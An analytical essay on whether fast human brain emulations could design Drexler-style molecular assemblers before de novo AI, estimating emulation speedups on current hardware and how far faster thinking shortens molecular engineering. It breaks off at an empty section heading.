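# Fast human brain emulations as molecular engineers in place of AI

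## The proposal and the terms it uses

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular person's brain into a computer in enough detail that the copy thinks and behaves as that person would. Such a copy (an emulation, or in older writing an "upload") could in principle run faster than a living brain. Some writers on nanotechnology and AI have wondered whether fast copies of people could design machines out of individual molecules, a job that others expect AI systems to do. The attraction is that a copied engineer might have human values as well as engineering skill, whereas an AI system built from scratch might not. Neither human emulations nor the most ambitious molecular machines exist yet.

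### Molecular engineering and assemblers

Molecular engineering is the design of machines and materials whose atoms are arranged according to a plan. K. Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), contrasts it with "bulk technology", which covers nearly everything from chipping flint to making microchips. Even the chip makers of his day deposited atoms on a surface in large groups, and a single transistor held trillions of them. Ordinary chemistry works at the right scale but gives little control over where the pieces go. Chemists stir molecules together and let them collide, so the largest complex molecules they could make to a plan at the time were chains, which offer only one place for the next piece to attach. Stirring can seldom replace one particular hydrogen atom out of a hundred on the surface of a rounded molecule.

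Living cells manage better. An enzyme holds small molecules in the right position until a bond forms, and a ribosome (the cell's protein-building machine) follows instructions on a strand of RNA. Drexler's argument is that engineers could design new proteins to do similar work, use those protein machines to build machines of tougher stuff, and arrive in the end at what he names assemblers. An assembler is a molecular machine that brings reactive molecules up against a workpiece and bonds a few atoms at a time, under program control, until a complex structure is complete. It could build almost any stable arrangement of atoms, including more assemblers. Drexler also describes the reverse device, a disassembler, which takes an object apart a few atoms at a time and records what it removes. (That one matters here because a brain is an object too.)

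A laboratory that hired twenty chemists and engineers to design a first assembler by Drexler's route would need them to choose protein chains that fold predictably, fit the folded parts together into a programmable machine, decide which small molecules it will handle and in what order, and check that thermal motion will not disrupt its work. Much of this is desk work, and they could do some of it before anyone has the tools to build the assembler, a practice Drexler calls design-ahead.

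The aims of the twenty designers also matter. Drexler thinks that dangerous self-copying machines would be far simpler to design than the systems that could stop them, and he expects a period of danger even if a well-meaning group gets to assemblers first. He therefore wants that group to keep early replicators behind walls and build them so that they cannot evolve. These precautions don't help if the designers themselves have bad or alien aims.

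### Scan, model, run

The standard technical account of emulation is *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It describes three steps: scan a particular brain's structure in detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model on suitable hardware, with a simulated or robotic body through which the emulated person can see and act.

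The scan has to yield, among other things, the connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the synapses that connect them. To run, the model also needs rules for calculating each state of the brain from the one before. The rules by which neurons and synapses change with experience, here called the update rules, matter most for an engineering team because learning and memory depend on them. Without them, an emulated chemist could discuss the chemistry she knew on the day of the scan but could not form lasting memories of new results. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the field along similar lines into neural dynamics (recording what brains do), connectomics (reconstructing how they are wired) and computational neuroscience (simulating them).

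Sandberg and Bostrom treat it as an important hypothesis that complete information about a brain's parts, plus the local rules, should be enough to emulate it without a theory of how the whole produces thought. The people who assemble it all might never learn why a given patch of cortex is organised as it is.

They also separate emulation from simulation, and the difference will matter when the question turns to values. A simulation reproduces outward results. An emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of detail. Put formally, let the original system have a state *x*(*t*) that changes with its inputs *I* by a rule *f*, and let it produce outputs by a rule *g*:

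*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A second system, with its own state *X*(*t*) and its own rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it starts from a matching state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f* under a mapping that pairs each state of one system with a state of the other. A chatbot trained on a chemist's papers and letters to answer as she would is at best a simulation of her. An emulation of her has parts that correspond to her neurons, and it answers as she would because those parts interact as her neurons do.

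Sandberg and Bostrom think it unlikely that recording enough of her life would achieve the same thing, because the recording would contain too little information. They estimate that a brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, distributed across a matrix of 10^22 possible connections, while a recording of a whole lifetime would contain less than 2 × 10^14 bits.

They acknowledge that the strict definition is too strict for brains. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the two histories no longer resemble each other, so an emulated chemist's thoughts will diverge from the living chemist's. The looser standard is that the model's errors should stay smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might well have done. An emulation's fidelity is how closely it matches the original, in this looser sense, in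 thought, learning and character.

How detailed the model must be is an open question. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from boxes labelled with mental functions down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's attendees chose levels in the middle of the range, between a network of spiking neurons with changing synapses and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside each compartment of a cell. Two were more optimistic, and two others thought early emulations might need to follow the states of protein complexes.

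Subjective time is time as the emulated person experiences it. The speedup is subjective time divided by elapsed calendar time, so a team with a speedup of 100 lives through a century in a calendar year. Hardware estimates are in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a processor that AI companies have bought in very large numbers.

### Other ways to staff the team

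The laboratory could also give the job to AI. De novo AI is AI that people design or train from scratch. It includes today's language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing but are not made by scanning a brain. Brain-like AI, also called "neuromorphic" in the literature, uses some of the principles that make brains intelligent without copying any particular person. Researchers work out those principles, build them into a system of their own, and use other algorithms for the rest.

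This division follows Eth (2017), *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, which compares the safety of the routes and places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between brain-like AI and emulation. Eth notes that brain-like AI requires more conceptual understanding of how brains work, while emulation requires more detailed knowledge of them. If the laboratory emulates its twenty engineers, it knows whose minds are working on the assembler. A brain-like system resembles a human mind to some extent but does not reproduce any particular person's, and its builders may have left out traits they did not need, including compassion.

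### Where the idea came from

People imagined moving minds into machines long before anyone proposed using those minds as workers. Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to the physicist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic ones, and to science fiction from the 1950s on. The first careful technical analysis they know of is a 1989 report by Ralph Merkle on mapping the brain's connections with electron microscopes and image-analysis software.

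Drexler had proposed a use for brain copying three years earlier, in his book's chapter on automated engineering (chapter 5). He separates "technical AI", which deals with the physical world, from "social AI", which deals with people and could pass for one in conversation, and he expects the technical kind to matter more for the race to molecular technology. But he thinks writing a truly intelligent program would take new science, which nobody can schedule. So he suggests copying the brain, which avoids the question of whether people are clever enough to program intelligence. He argues that researchers could copy the brain's neural patterns into another medium without understanding how those patterns add up to thought, just as a photocopier reproduces a page without reading it. They would learn how neurons work, build artificial ones that interact in the same way, and connect them in the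 same arrangement. Because every part would work faster, the whole would too, by a factor of about a million on his rough estimate. He thinks the need for experiments would slow engineers built this way less than one might expect.

Drexler wants fast engineering minds, and he proposes copying a brain as a fallback in case nobody can program one. He does not offer copying as a way to keep human values. Readers who come to the proposal from the later literature can easily miss both points. In chapter 11, where he discusses whether people could trust advanced AI, he relies on redundancy, independently designed parts that check one another, and institutions with checks and balances. He also remarks that an automated engineering system probably need not resemble a person.

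The proposal also reverses Drexler's order of events by giving emulations the laboratory's original job of developing the first assembler. In Drexler's account, human engineers develop it with increasingly capable design software. Neurobiologists study the brain with molecular machines the size of viruses, and assemblers build the hardware that runs the copied patterns. The copied minds then push the technology towards its physical limits.

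Robin Hanson's 1994 article in *Extropy* put the focus on particular people. Hanson, an economist, starts from a worry close to Drexler's, that designing intelligence from scratch may be among the hardest tasks there are. He compares uploading to porting, or moving existing software to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, provided they understand the language it is written in. His uploads are volunteers with careers, who write novels, do mathematics, practise contract law and take out loans to pay for copies of themselves. He discusses nanotechnology as hardware, working out the size and power needs of a tiny body with a nanomechanical brain, and in a note on how suddenly assemblers might arrive, but he does not give uploads the job of designing assemblers. He expects competition among copies to change their values, perhaps very fast, and does not present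 uploading as a way to preserve them. Such change is one form of what later sections call value drift: a change in what a mind cares about that the mind itself, or those relying on it, would not have endorsed beforehand.

*Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* states the safety motive explicitly. It is an undated talk by Anna Salamon on her joint work with Shulman, published as a transcript by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. By emulations, Salamon and Shulman mean copies of specific individuals, which they consider better known quantities than AIs: "They have our values." Salamon immediately qualifies this with a "maybe". The emulations would work on developing AI carefully. If the leader in an arms race is four years ahead and its emulated researchers run a thousand times faster than biological humans, they have four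 thousand subjective years to design safety measures. The talk does not discuss molecular engineering.

Eth has much the same job in mind. He would like society to upload unusually intelligent and ethical people first and then have them create de novo AI safely, rather than go straight to de novo AI. He also writes a good deal about nanotechnology, but as a tool that could provide new materials for computers and probes small enough to record what happens inside a living synapse. A later dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, about a talk by a researcher who goes by davidad, states the motive most bluntly, which is to run alignment researchers (the people who try to get AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) faster instead of making them more productive.

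### The argument in six premises

The two halves of the argument come from different sources. Drexler wrote about fast minds doing molecular engineering, but did not rely on human values to make them trustworthy. Salamon, Shulman and Eth wrote about emulations that bring human values with them, but had them work on AI. Combining the two ideas gives a tempting plan in which a laboratory scans twenty able engineers of good character, runs the emulations fast, and gets a design for an assembler before a de novo AI system produces one. The design would come from people whose aims one can more or less understand. The plan depends on six premises.

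1. Emulations can run much faster than living brains.
2. Fast thinking speeds up molecular engineering, so that a team with decades of subjective time reaches a working assembler much sooner by the calendar.
3. A copy of a person keeps that person's human values.
4. Those values survive speedup and copying.
5. Scanning a brain does not require the nanotechnology that the emulations are supposed to invent.
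6. Emulations can arrive before capable de novo AI.

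## How fast an emulated brain could run

Estimates of an emulation's speedup over a biological brain range from a few times to about a million times, mostly because they assume different kinds of computers.

### Drexler's factor of a million

Drexler bases his estimate of a millionfold speedup on two comparisons. A synapse takes thousandths of a second to respond, while the experimental electronic switches of 1986 responded about a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at under 100 metres a second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. A device wired like a brain depends on both switching and signal travel, so the smaller gain, a factor of a million, limits its overall speedup.

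He thinks the true figure could be higher. Wires made by assemblers would be thinner than nerve fibres, and mechanical computers of molecular size would be smaller than synapses, so circuitry equivalent to a brain's might fit into less than a cubic centimetre. Shorter paths and faster signals would then give a speedup of more than ten million. Because heat is an obstacle, he settles for a design he calls conservative, which runs a million times faster than a brain and gives off a million times as much heat.

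This machine is a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of cooling channels lined with circuits. Water enters at the top through a high-pressure pipe, and cables supply 15 megawatts. Three tons of boiling-hot water leave through the drain every minute.

The numbers are consistent. Fifteen megawatts is a million times 15 watts, roughly the power a living brain uses. Three tons a minute is 50 kilograms a second, and 15 megawatts heats that much water by about 72 °C, enough to bring it from warm room temperature to a boil. Drexler puts the cost of ten seconds of electricity at about a dollar, which is cheap for 42 kilowatt-hours, but a difference of a few dollars wouldn't matter.

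Drexler also claims that the block does an engineer's work-year every ten seconds. Ten seconds at a millionfold speedup is ten million subjective seconds, or about 2,800 hours. An engineer who works eight hours every day of the year puts in 2,920 hours, and one who takes weekends and holidays off about 2,000. So the claim is right for a machine that never stops working. An emulated engineer who sleeps, eats and takes evenings off, as the laboratory's twenty would, needs a full subjective year to do a year's work, which takes about 32 seconds. This correction hardly weakens Drexler's case, since each engineer would still live through 114 years in an hour.

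The engineers lack the block, which in Drexler's account only assemblers can build. His switching speeds came from real devices, and electrical signals do travel that fast, but ordinary electronics can't provide a separate switch for every synapse, all working at once, in a space small enough for signals to cross almost immediately. The assemblers also have to stay inside the block after they build it. Real synapses change their structure as a brain learns, so for the block to learn as well as think, Drexler surrounds each switch with nanocomputers and assemblers that rebuild it in response to patterns of activity.

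This is a serious problem for a laboratory that wants to use fast emulations to design the first assembler, because the millionfold speedup is available only once that assembler exists. It isn't a problem for Drexler, who expects assemblers to come first.

### What a human brain demands of ordinary chips

A laboratory without assemblers has to run its emulated engineers on processors it can buy or rent. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the hardware requirements as radically uncertain, because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They cite a range of 10^15 to 10^30 arithmetic operations per second from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap.

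Zanichelli and colleagues work through two example models to get a more definite estimate. The simpler one treats each neuron as a single point that adds up incoming current, leaks some of it away and fires at a threshold (a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron). The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments, tracks the ion currents in each, and gives every synapse a stock of resources that runs down with use and then recovers. Both models leave out neuromodulators, glial cells and long-term plasticity, and without long-term plasticity they could not form new memories. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that a realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments. With those caveats, they conclude that emulating a human brain would need a very large cluster, but that frontier systems such as xAI's Colossus, which began with 100,000 H100s, could run it.

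That conclusion is worth checking for the dearer model. Such simulations usually advance time in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps for each second of brain time. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and something like 170 trillion synapses. Each synapse in this model has three changing quantities, and updating them takes about eight operations. The synapses therefore need

8 × 10^4 × 1.7 × 10^14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second.

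Simulating the neurons adds little to the total computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron takes up to 4 million operations per second to simulate. At that rate, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 3.4 × 10^17 operations per second.

Colossus has a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, several times what a real-time emulation needs. But an H100 reaches its share of that peak only when it multiplies large, dense blocks of numbers, as language models require. A brain's connections are sparse and irregular. On such work an H100 performs about 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second at ordinary precision, so a real-time emulation would need around 200,000 of them. Data movement is a tighter limit. If the processors read 16 bytes for every synapse at every step, they have to move 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second, which would take nine million H100s at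 about 3 × 10^12 bytes per second each.

Nearly all of that work is unnecessary. Neurons fire only a few times a second on average, so almost no synapses receive a spike in any given step. An "event-driven" simulation leaves a synapse alone until a spike arrives, then works out in one calculation how far its state has decayed since the last one. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to cut the computing load by several orders of magnitude, even for the more demanding model. Their own figure for the computation per neuron suggests a smaller saving for that model. Its neurons change continuously and still need an update at every step, so the total cannot fall below 3.4 × 10^17, about a fortieth of the original. About 5,000 H100s could handle the arithmetic at that level.

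At that point, storage becomes a tighter limit than arithmetic. The processors must keep the state of every synapse in fast memory, even inactive ones, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. Simulating learning roughly doubles the storage per synapse, because a synapse that can change in lasting ways needs extra numbers to record its recent history.

| State held in memory for one brain | Petabytes | H100-equivalents |
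|---|---|---|
| All synapses, no long-term learning (16 bytes each) | 2.7 | 34,000 |
| All synapses, with learning (32 bytes each) | 5.4 | 68,000 |
| With learning, many values stored at lower precision | about 3.5 | 44,000 |
| The same, with some of the weakest synapses dropped | about 2 | 25,000 |
| The same, with most of the weaker synapses dropped | about 1 | 12,500 |

A reasonable rough range is 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents per emulation, with about 20,000 in the middle. The middle figure assumes that programmers can discard a good share of the weaker synapses without harming the person, which nobody has tested on a detailed brain model. Still, the order of magnitude looks right. Zanichelli and colleagues give 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per mouse neuron. For 86 billion neurons, that comes to 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, enough to fill the memory of 16,000 to 32,000 H100s. They also report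 that El Capitan, a supercomputer with more than 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, is already running, so a machine that could at least hold one such emulation exists.

Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. The twenty engineers would need 400,000 H100-equivalents, four times as many as the original Colossus had, and would cost about $7 billion a year.

At about 700 watts each, 20,000 H100s draw 14 megawatts, not counting cooling. Drexler allows almost the same power for the sapphire block, to run a mind a million times faster than a biological one.

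### Why a few times real time is the limit

The same 20,000 processors could run somewhat faster than real time, but the 0.1-millisecond time step limits the speedup. The processors have 100 microseconds to complete each step at real time, 20 microseconds at a speedup of 5, and 10 microseconds at a speedup of 10.

Each processor simulates 4.3 million neurons. Advancing them all by one step takes about 13 microseconds, even if the programmers use low-precision arithmetic and reach the chip's full theoretical speed. A speedup of 10 is out of reach for a fleet of this size because it would allow only about 10 microseconds per step. A speedup of 5 leaves about 7 microseconds for the remaining work, which includes updating the synapses and sending messages about which neurons have fired. The next step depends on those messages, so every processor has to wait for the slowest one, and the fleet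 could reach a speedup of about 5 at most.

Even 5 may be too high, because it ignores memory bandwidth. If each neuron fires once a second, the emulation must access 170 trillion synapses for every second of brain time. At 64 bytes per access, that is about 1.1 × 10^16 bytes. The fleet can move 6 × 10^16 bytes per second, which would allow a speedup of 5.5 if the memory worked at its full rate. But spikes arrive at synapses scattered all over memory, and scattered access usually achieves only 10 to 30 percent of the full rate. Dropping the weaker synapses would recover some of the lost speed. A speedup of one to three is more plausible than five, and a brain whose neurons fire more often would run more slowly still.

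A laboratory with more money could spread each engineer over more processors. With ten times as many, each processor would hold a tenth of the neurons and synapses. Speed would rise in proportion to the number of processors, at the same cost per hour of subjective time, until network delay became the limit. At a speedup of 100, a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message and its reply take to travel between two machines. Better network equipment can help only up to a point, because light needs half a microsecond to cover 100 metres of glass fibre, and adding processors makes the building bigger.

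The small size of Drexler's block matters for the same reason. At a speedup of a million, 0.1 milliseconds of brain time lasts a tenth of a billionth of a second. Light travels 3 centimetres in that time, so a brain that fast has to be about the size of a coffee mug.

### The simulations people have run

Researchers have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes one with 86 billion simple spiking neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, running on 14,012 graphics processors. When the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds. It took 79 seconds at 15 firings a second and 119 seconds at 30. The speed people sometimes quote for this work, 1/120 of real time, is for the slowest case.

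The model was also far simpler than anything in the table above. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a simulation of the same size on a cluster with the same number of nodes, gives a time step of 1 millisecond, ten times coarser than the usual 0.1 milliseconds. The graphics processors had 16 gigabytes of memory each, or 224 terabytes in total. That is less than 5 bytes per synapse, while an emulation that can learn might need 32.

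If the timings in the earlier paper come from the same 1-millisecond step, the cluster took at least 65 milliseconds to compute each step. A detailed emulation with a speedup of 5 would have to finish a step in 20 microseconds, more than 3,000 times faster, and its neurons would be more complicated. Better hardware makes up only a little of this difference, since 20,000 H100s have about four times the memory bandwidth of that cluster.

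Better software might close much more of the gap. The researchers found that placing neurons carefully on processors cut the heaviest traffic between processors by up to about half, compared with filling each processor in turn. Zanichelli and colleagues note that AI companies have spent a decade learning to spread their work across huge clusters, while most computational neuroscience still runs on one processor or a few. The existing simulations are therefore slow partly because little effort has gone into them, and 1/120 is not a fixed limit. But a speed of 5 would be a very large improvement, and nobody has yet run a detailed human-scale model even at real time.

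### What could raise the speed

The hardware will improve, though unevenly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips only 1.4-fold. If those rates continue, a tenfold gain takes about four years in arithmetic, ten in memory bandwidth and nearly fourteen in connection bandwidth. Emulations depend mostly on memory and connection bandwidth, so each new generation of chips speeds them up much less than it speeds up arithmetic. Newer processors also hold more memory (Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes), which lets a brain fit on fewer of them. That lowers the cost more than it raises the speed, because each processor then has to simulate more neurons.

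Simpler neurons would shorten each step. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of brain time, compared with up to 4,000 for their five-compartment neuron. The 13 microseconds of neuron work would shrink to almost nothing. But the synapses would still fill the memory and their data would still have to be moved, so the laboratory would have to buy more processors to turn the saved time into speed. Less frequent messages between processors would also help. Spikes take time to travel along nerve fibres, so processors that hold distant parts of the brain may not need to communicate every 0.1 milliseconds.

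With all of these savings, and assuming that 20,000 processors give a speedup of about 2, a speedup of 50 for a single engineer would take roughly half a million processors and cost a million dollars an hour. This is extremely expensive but physically possible. Later sections discuss the harder question of whether an engineer made of such simple neurons would still be the same person.

Specialised chips are probably the best way to run emulations faster without assemblers. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, and each one in a fleet of 20,000 would have to simulate more than 8 billion synapses, so it processes them in turn. A chip with a separate circuit for each synapse could update them all at once. Neuromorphic chips are a step towards this, as they keep memory close to the circuits that use it and compute only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues give the 2024 example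 of Hala Point, an Intel system at Sandia National Laboratories with over 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these systems would match the number of neurons in a human brain, but matching its synapses would take about 1,300. Zanichelli and colleagues also caution that neurons with continuously changing ion currents are hard to fit into an event-driven design, and that such a design saves less computation in densely connected networks where many neurons fire at once.

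Distillation, which means training a smaller neural network to reproduce what the emulation does, could reduce the computation needed the most. If a distilled engineer needed only 10^15 operations per second, the bottom of the roadmap's range, and if her network consisted of the dense multiplications that AI chips are good at, a single H100 could in principle run her at about real time. A modest cluster could then run the whole team, and speedups of tenfold or more would seem much more plausible.

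Nobody knows whether this would work for a whole person. Training a network to predict an emulation's next few seconds is a fairly ordinary machine-learning problem. Capturing how she changes her mind over a year of difficult design work may require examples of her doing so, and only the slow, expensive emulation could provide them, after living through that year. A network trained to match her behaviour is also a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, like the chatbot trained on the chemist's letters, though with far better data. If the laboratory wanted emulations because a copy works the way the original does, distillation may lose that advantage. Training separate networks to match the activity of separate brain regions would preserve more of the structure, if brains can be divided that neatly.

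Hanson's 1994 article treats speed partly as an economic choice. He expects the first emulations to work mostly with ordinary people and with physical processes that suit an ordinary human pace, so running much faster might not repay the cost of the hardware. Once emulations made up more of the economy, whole communities of them could settle on a higher common speed. A laboratory that emulates all twenty of its engineers together could start with such a community, at least for conversations among the engineers. Their instruments and computers would seem slower to them, though. Hanson thinks fast emulations would use computers less for that reason, which would be a problem for engineers whose work depends on simulating molecules.

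Hanson does calculate one much higher speed, for an emulation with a tiny physical body. An emulation might want a body that keeps up with its thoughts, and small bodies can move faster than large ones. Assuming a brain needs 10^15 instructions per second, he calculates that an emulation about 7 millimetres tall could carry its own brain, move and think about 260 times faster than a person, and use about 16 watts. 260 times the power of a living brain would be nearly 4 kilowatts. But the tiny body's brain is one of Drexler's nanomechanical computers, so this engineer, too, could not exist before molecular manufacturing.

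## How far fast thinking shortens molecular engineering

Speeding up an emulation shortens only the part of a project that engineers spend thinking. Molecular engineers also wait for computers to finish simulations, for chemists to make molecules and for microscopes to cool, and an emulated engineer waits just as long as a biological one. So the benefit of emulating the laboratory's twenty engineers depends on how their work divides between thinking and waiting. One small design problem, a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms at a chosen spot, has a public record long enough to show this division.

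### A tool for placing carbon atoms

An assembler would build things by mechanosynthesis, which means pushing a reactive molecule against a chosen spot until a bond forms there. *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (Freitas and Merkle, 2008) proposes nine tools for building diamond this way. Of the three main tools, one removes a hydrogen atom, one adds a hydrogen atom and one places a pair of carbon atoms. The other six support them. The study is purely theoretical, but Freitas and Merkle (the same Ralph Merkle who wrote the 1989 report on mapping the brain) have also co-written experimental papers from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company that makes and tests such tools.

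The design begins with a choice of structure. CBN's main tool is a molecule built around a rigid cage of carbon atoms, with a germanium atom replacing one of the carbons. Three legs end in oxygen atoms, which bond to a silicon surface and hold the molecule upright. The carbon pair sits on top of the germanium atom, under an iodine atom that keeps it from reacting too early. Engineers can work out this structure at a desk, and the time they need depends on how fast they think, so a speedup of 5 cuts it to a fifth.

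The engineers then compute whether the tool is stable and whether it will release the carbon pair. Most of this step is spent waiting for simulations. A team that included Freitas and Merkle used over 100,000 processor-hours to simulate an earlier germanium tool placing a carbon pair on diamond, according to *diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface* from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that Drexler co-founded to promote nanotechnology. That much computation would take about eleven years on one processor, or about four days on a thousand if the work divides evenly. An engineer with a speedup of 50 would experience those four days as about seven months. Adding processors would shorten the wait, but only until the calculation could not be divided further. The emulations would also need the same kind of hardware.

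Simulation also leaves some questions open. Once the tool's carbon pair has bonded to a silicon surface, pulling the tool away has to break a bond. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) calculated a strength of 5.213 electronvolts for the carbon pair's bond to the tool's germanium and 5.184 electronvolts for its bond to the silicon. The carbon stays on the surface if the germanium bond breaks, and on the tool if the silicon bond breaks. The tool may also pull a silicon atom out of the surface. The two calculated strengths differ by only about half a percent, and Blue and colleagues acknowledge that such a small difference in a simplified model makes the outcome hard to predict.

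The researchers had to run the experiment because bond strengths alone could not predict how often the tool would leave its carbon pair on the surface. On bare silicon, it did so in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 percent. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same tool on hydrogen-coated silicon, from which they had removed two hydrogen atoms to expose a bonding site. Their calculation again gave a near tie between the two bonds, but the tool left its carbon in the intended position in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent.

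Making the tool and its building site takes laboratory time. Chemists have to synthesise the tool molecule. The building site is the flattened top of a silicon pyramid about 200 micrometres tall, which takes about three hours to etch at the rate measured in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025). The researchers also heat the silicon sample that will carry the tools to 650 °C for several hours to drive off gas, heat it to 1,200 °C for at least five minutes, and let it cool for at least twenty minutes. They warm the tool molecules for half an hour or more before depositing them, and run the experiment at 4.4 degrees above absolute zero. Zyvex Labs' *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture* proposes another method that would also take laboratory time, which is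 to fix a tool molecule upside down on a surface, grow a diamond handle around it and break the finished tool off.

Measurement is slow for a different reason, which is that the engineers must repeat it many times. After removing the iodine cap, they switch off the voltage, bring the tool and the surface together, draw them apart and take an image. If nothing has changed, they repeat the cycle 50 picometres closer (less than half the length of the carbon pair). Once something changes, they switch to a fresh tool molecule to take a clearer image of the result. Cowie and colleagues recorded 351 attempts at the four operations in one short building sequence, because they could not have judged how reliable each operation was from a handful of successes.

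Revising a tool's design takes a little more thinking. Blue and colleagues wanted a tool that would always pull silicon atoms out, so they replaced the germanium with carbon, reasoning that a stronger bond (5.488 electronvolts) would keep the carbon pair on the tool. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvin. They credit the single-atom swap, but they also gave the new tool shorter legs, and separating the effects of the two changes would take another experiment. An engineer can come up with a one-atom swap in a morning, but testing it means synthesising a new molecule and repeating the preparation and measurement.

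The calendar dates are consistent with this. A speaker described the earlier germanium tool at a conference in 2002, and the simulation appeared in 2006. Wang, an early investor in the project, writes in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* that the start-up that became CBN Nano was hiring by 2009. In 2026, CBN reported placing carbon pairs on silicon, but not yet on diamond. The group spent part of those twenty years finding money and building its own microscopes, and a fast engineer would have to wait for both.

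### A formula for the time saved

Let *H* be the time the engineers need for thinking, measured at ordinary human speed. Let *W* be the time they spend waiting on simulations and experiments, and let *s* be the speedup. If they never think and wait at the same time, the project takes

*T* = *H* / *s* + *W*.

In an invented example, biological engineers need 30 years to reach a first assembler, spending 18 of those years thinking and 12 waiting.

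| Speedup | Thinking | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 years | 12 years | 30 years |
| 2 | 9 years | 12 years | 21 years |
| 5 | 3.6 years | 12 years | 15.6 years |
| 50 | about 4 months | 12 years | 12.4 years |
| 1,000,000 | about 9 minutes | 12 years | 12 years |

The total never falls below 12 years, so no speedup can make the project more than 2.5 times faster. Computer designers use the same arithmetic, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a program gains when they speed up only part of it. In this example, a speedup of 5 saves 14.4 years, four fifths of the most that any speedup could save. Going from 5 to 50 saves about three more years. The modest speeds that ordinary chips might allow are therefore less of a handicap than they seem, and Drexler's millionfold speedup adds little.

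Nobody knows how much of the work of developing an assembler would be thinking, and the time saved depends heavily on that share. Thinking five times faster would shorten a 30-year project to 8.4 years if thinking took 27 of those years, but only to about 25 years if it took 6.

The formula also leaves out two habits of real engineers. They think while they wait, preparing the next experiment as the current one runs. If they could overlap the two perfectly, the biological team in the example would finish in 18 years and an emulated team in 12, so even an enormous speedup would save only six years. (The laboratory could pause its emulations during long waits, so that they neither get bored nor run up the bill.)

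Engineers can also think harder in order to run fewer experiments. If doubling the thinking time to 36 years let the team skip a third of the waiting, biological engineers would take 44 years instead of 30. At a speedup of 5, the total would barely change, from 15.6 years to 15.2. At a speedup of 50, it would fall from 12.4 years to 8.7. Very fast engineers would therefore have good reason to analyse every result exhaustively and simulate every alternative before running an experiment, though how much they gain depends on how often thinking can replace a test.

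More microscopes and technicians would also shorten the wait for results, at least for experiments that do not depend on one another, but they would do the same for biological human engineers.

### Drexler's answer on experiments

Drexler thinks that thought can often replace tests. He argues that engineers need so many experiments today because the behavior of bulk materials is hard to predict. Nobody can calculate exactly how a new alloy will behave after being forged and bent ten million times, since that depends on tiny cracks and details of the processing. Assemblers would remove this uncertainty by building objects to precise specifications. Designers would then experiment only when a test was quicker or cheaper than a calculation or, more rarely, when they lacked basic knowledge.

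The carbon tools give this some support. The carbon pairs that Cowie and colleagues placed on silicon stayed unchanged for days to weeks, and the same operation repeatedly produced the same structure. Blue and colleagues' redesign also fits Drexler's point that scientists have to predict how natural proteins fold, however difficult that is, while engineers can choose proteins that fold predictably. The redesign moved from a germanium tool that depended on a difference of 0.03 electronvolts between two bonds to a carbon tool with a difference of 0.3 electronvolts. The carbon tool behaved the same way all 163 times. An engineer with subjective years to spare could look for designs with wide margins like this everywhere.

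But engineers in this field still need experiments to learn which margins matter. The germanium tool had nearly the same calculated bond strengths on both surfaces, yet it succeeded 54 percent of the time on one and 93 percent on the other. Missing basic knowledge is a common reason to run a test in a field this young, though Drexler treats it as the rarer one.

Drexler also expects engineers with nanomachines to run experiments very quickly. They would design apparatus in seconds, and assemblers would build it without waiting for special parts or deliveries. Apparatus the size of a living cell would take minutes to build and could make a million motions per second, and engineers could easily run a million ordinary experiments at once. If he is right, *W* in the formula falls from years to far less, and high speedups become extremely valuable.

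This works only for engineers who already have assemblers. The laboratory emulated its team to design the first one, so the team has to use today's equipment, which requires hours of heating and repeated approaches 50 picometres at a time. Experiments that take minutes and Drexler's sapphire block both become available only after the team has finished that job.

### Whether an assembler is possible

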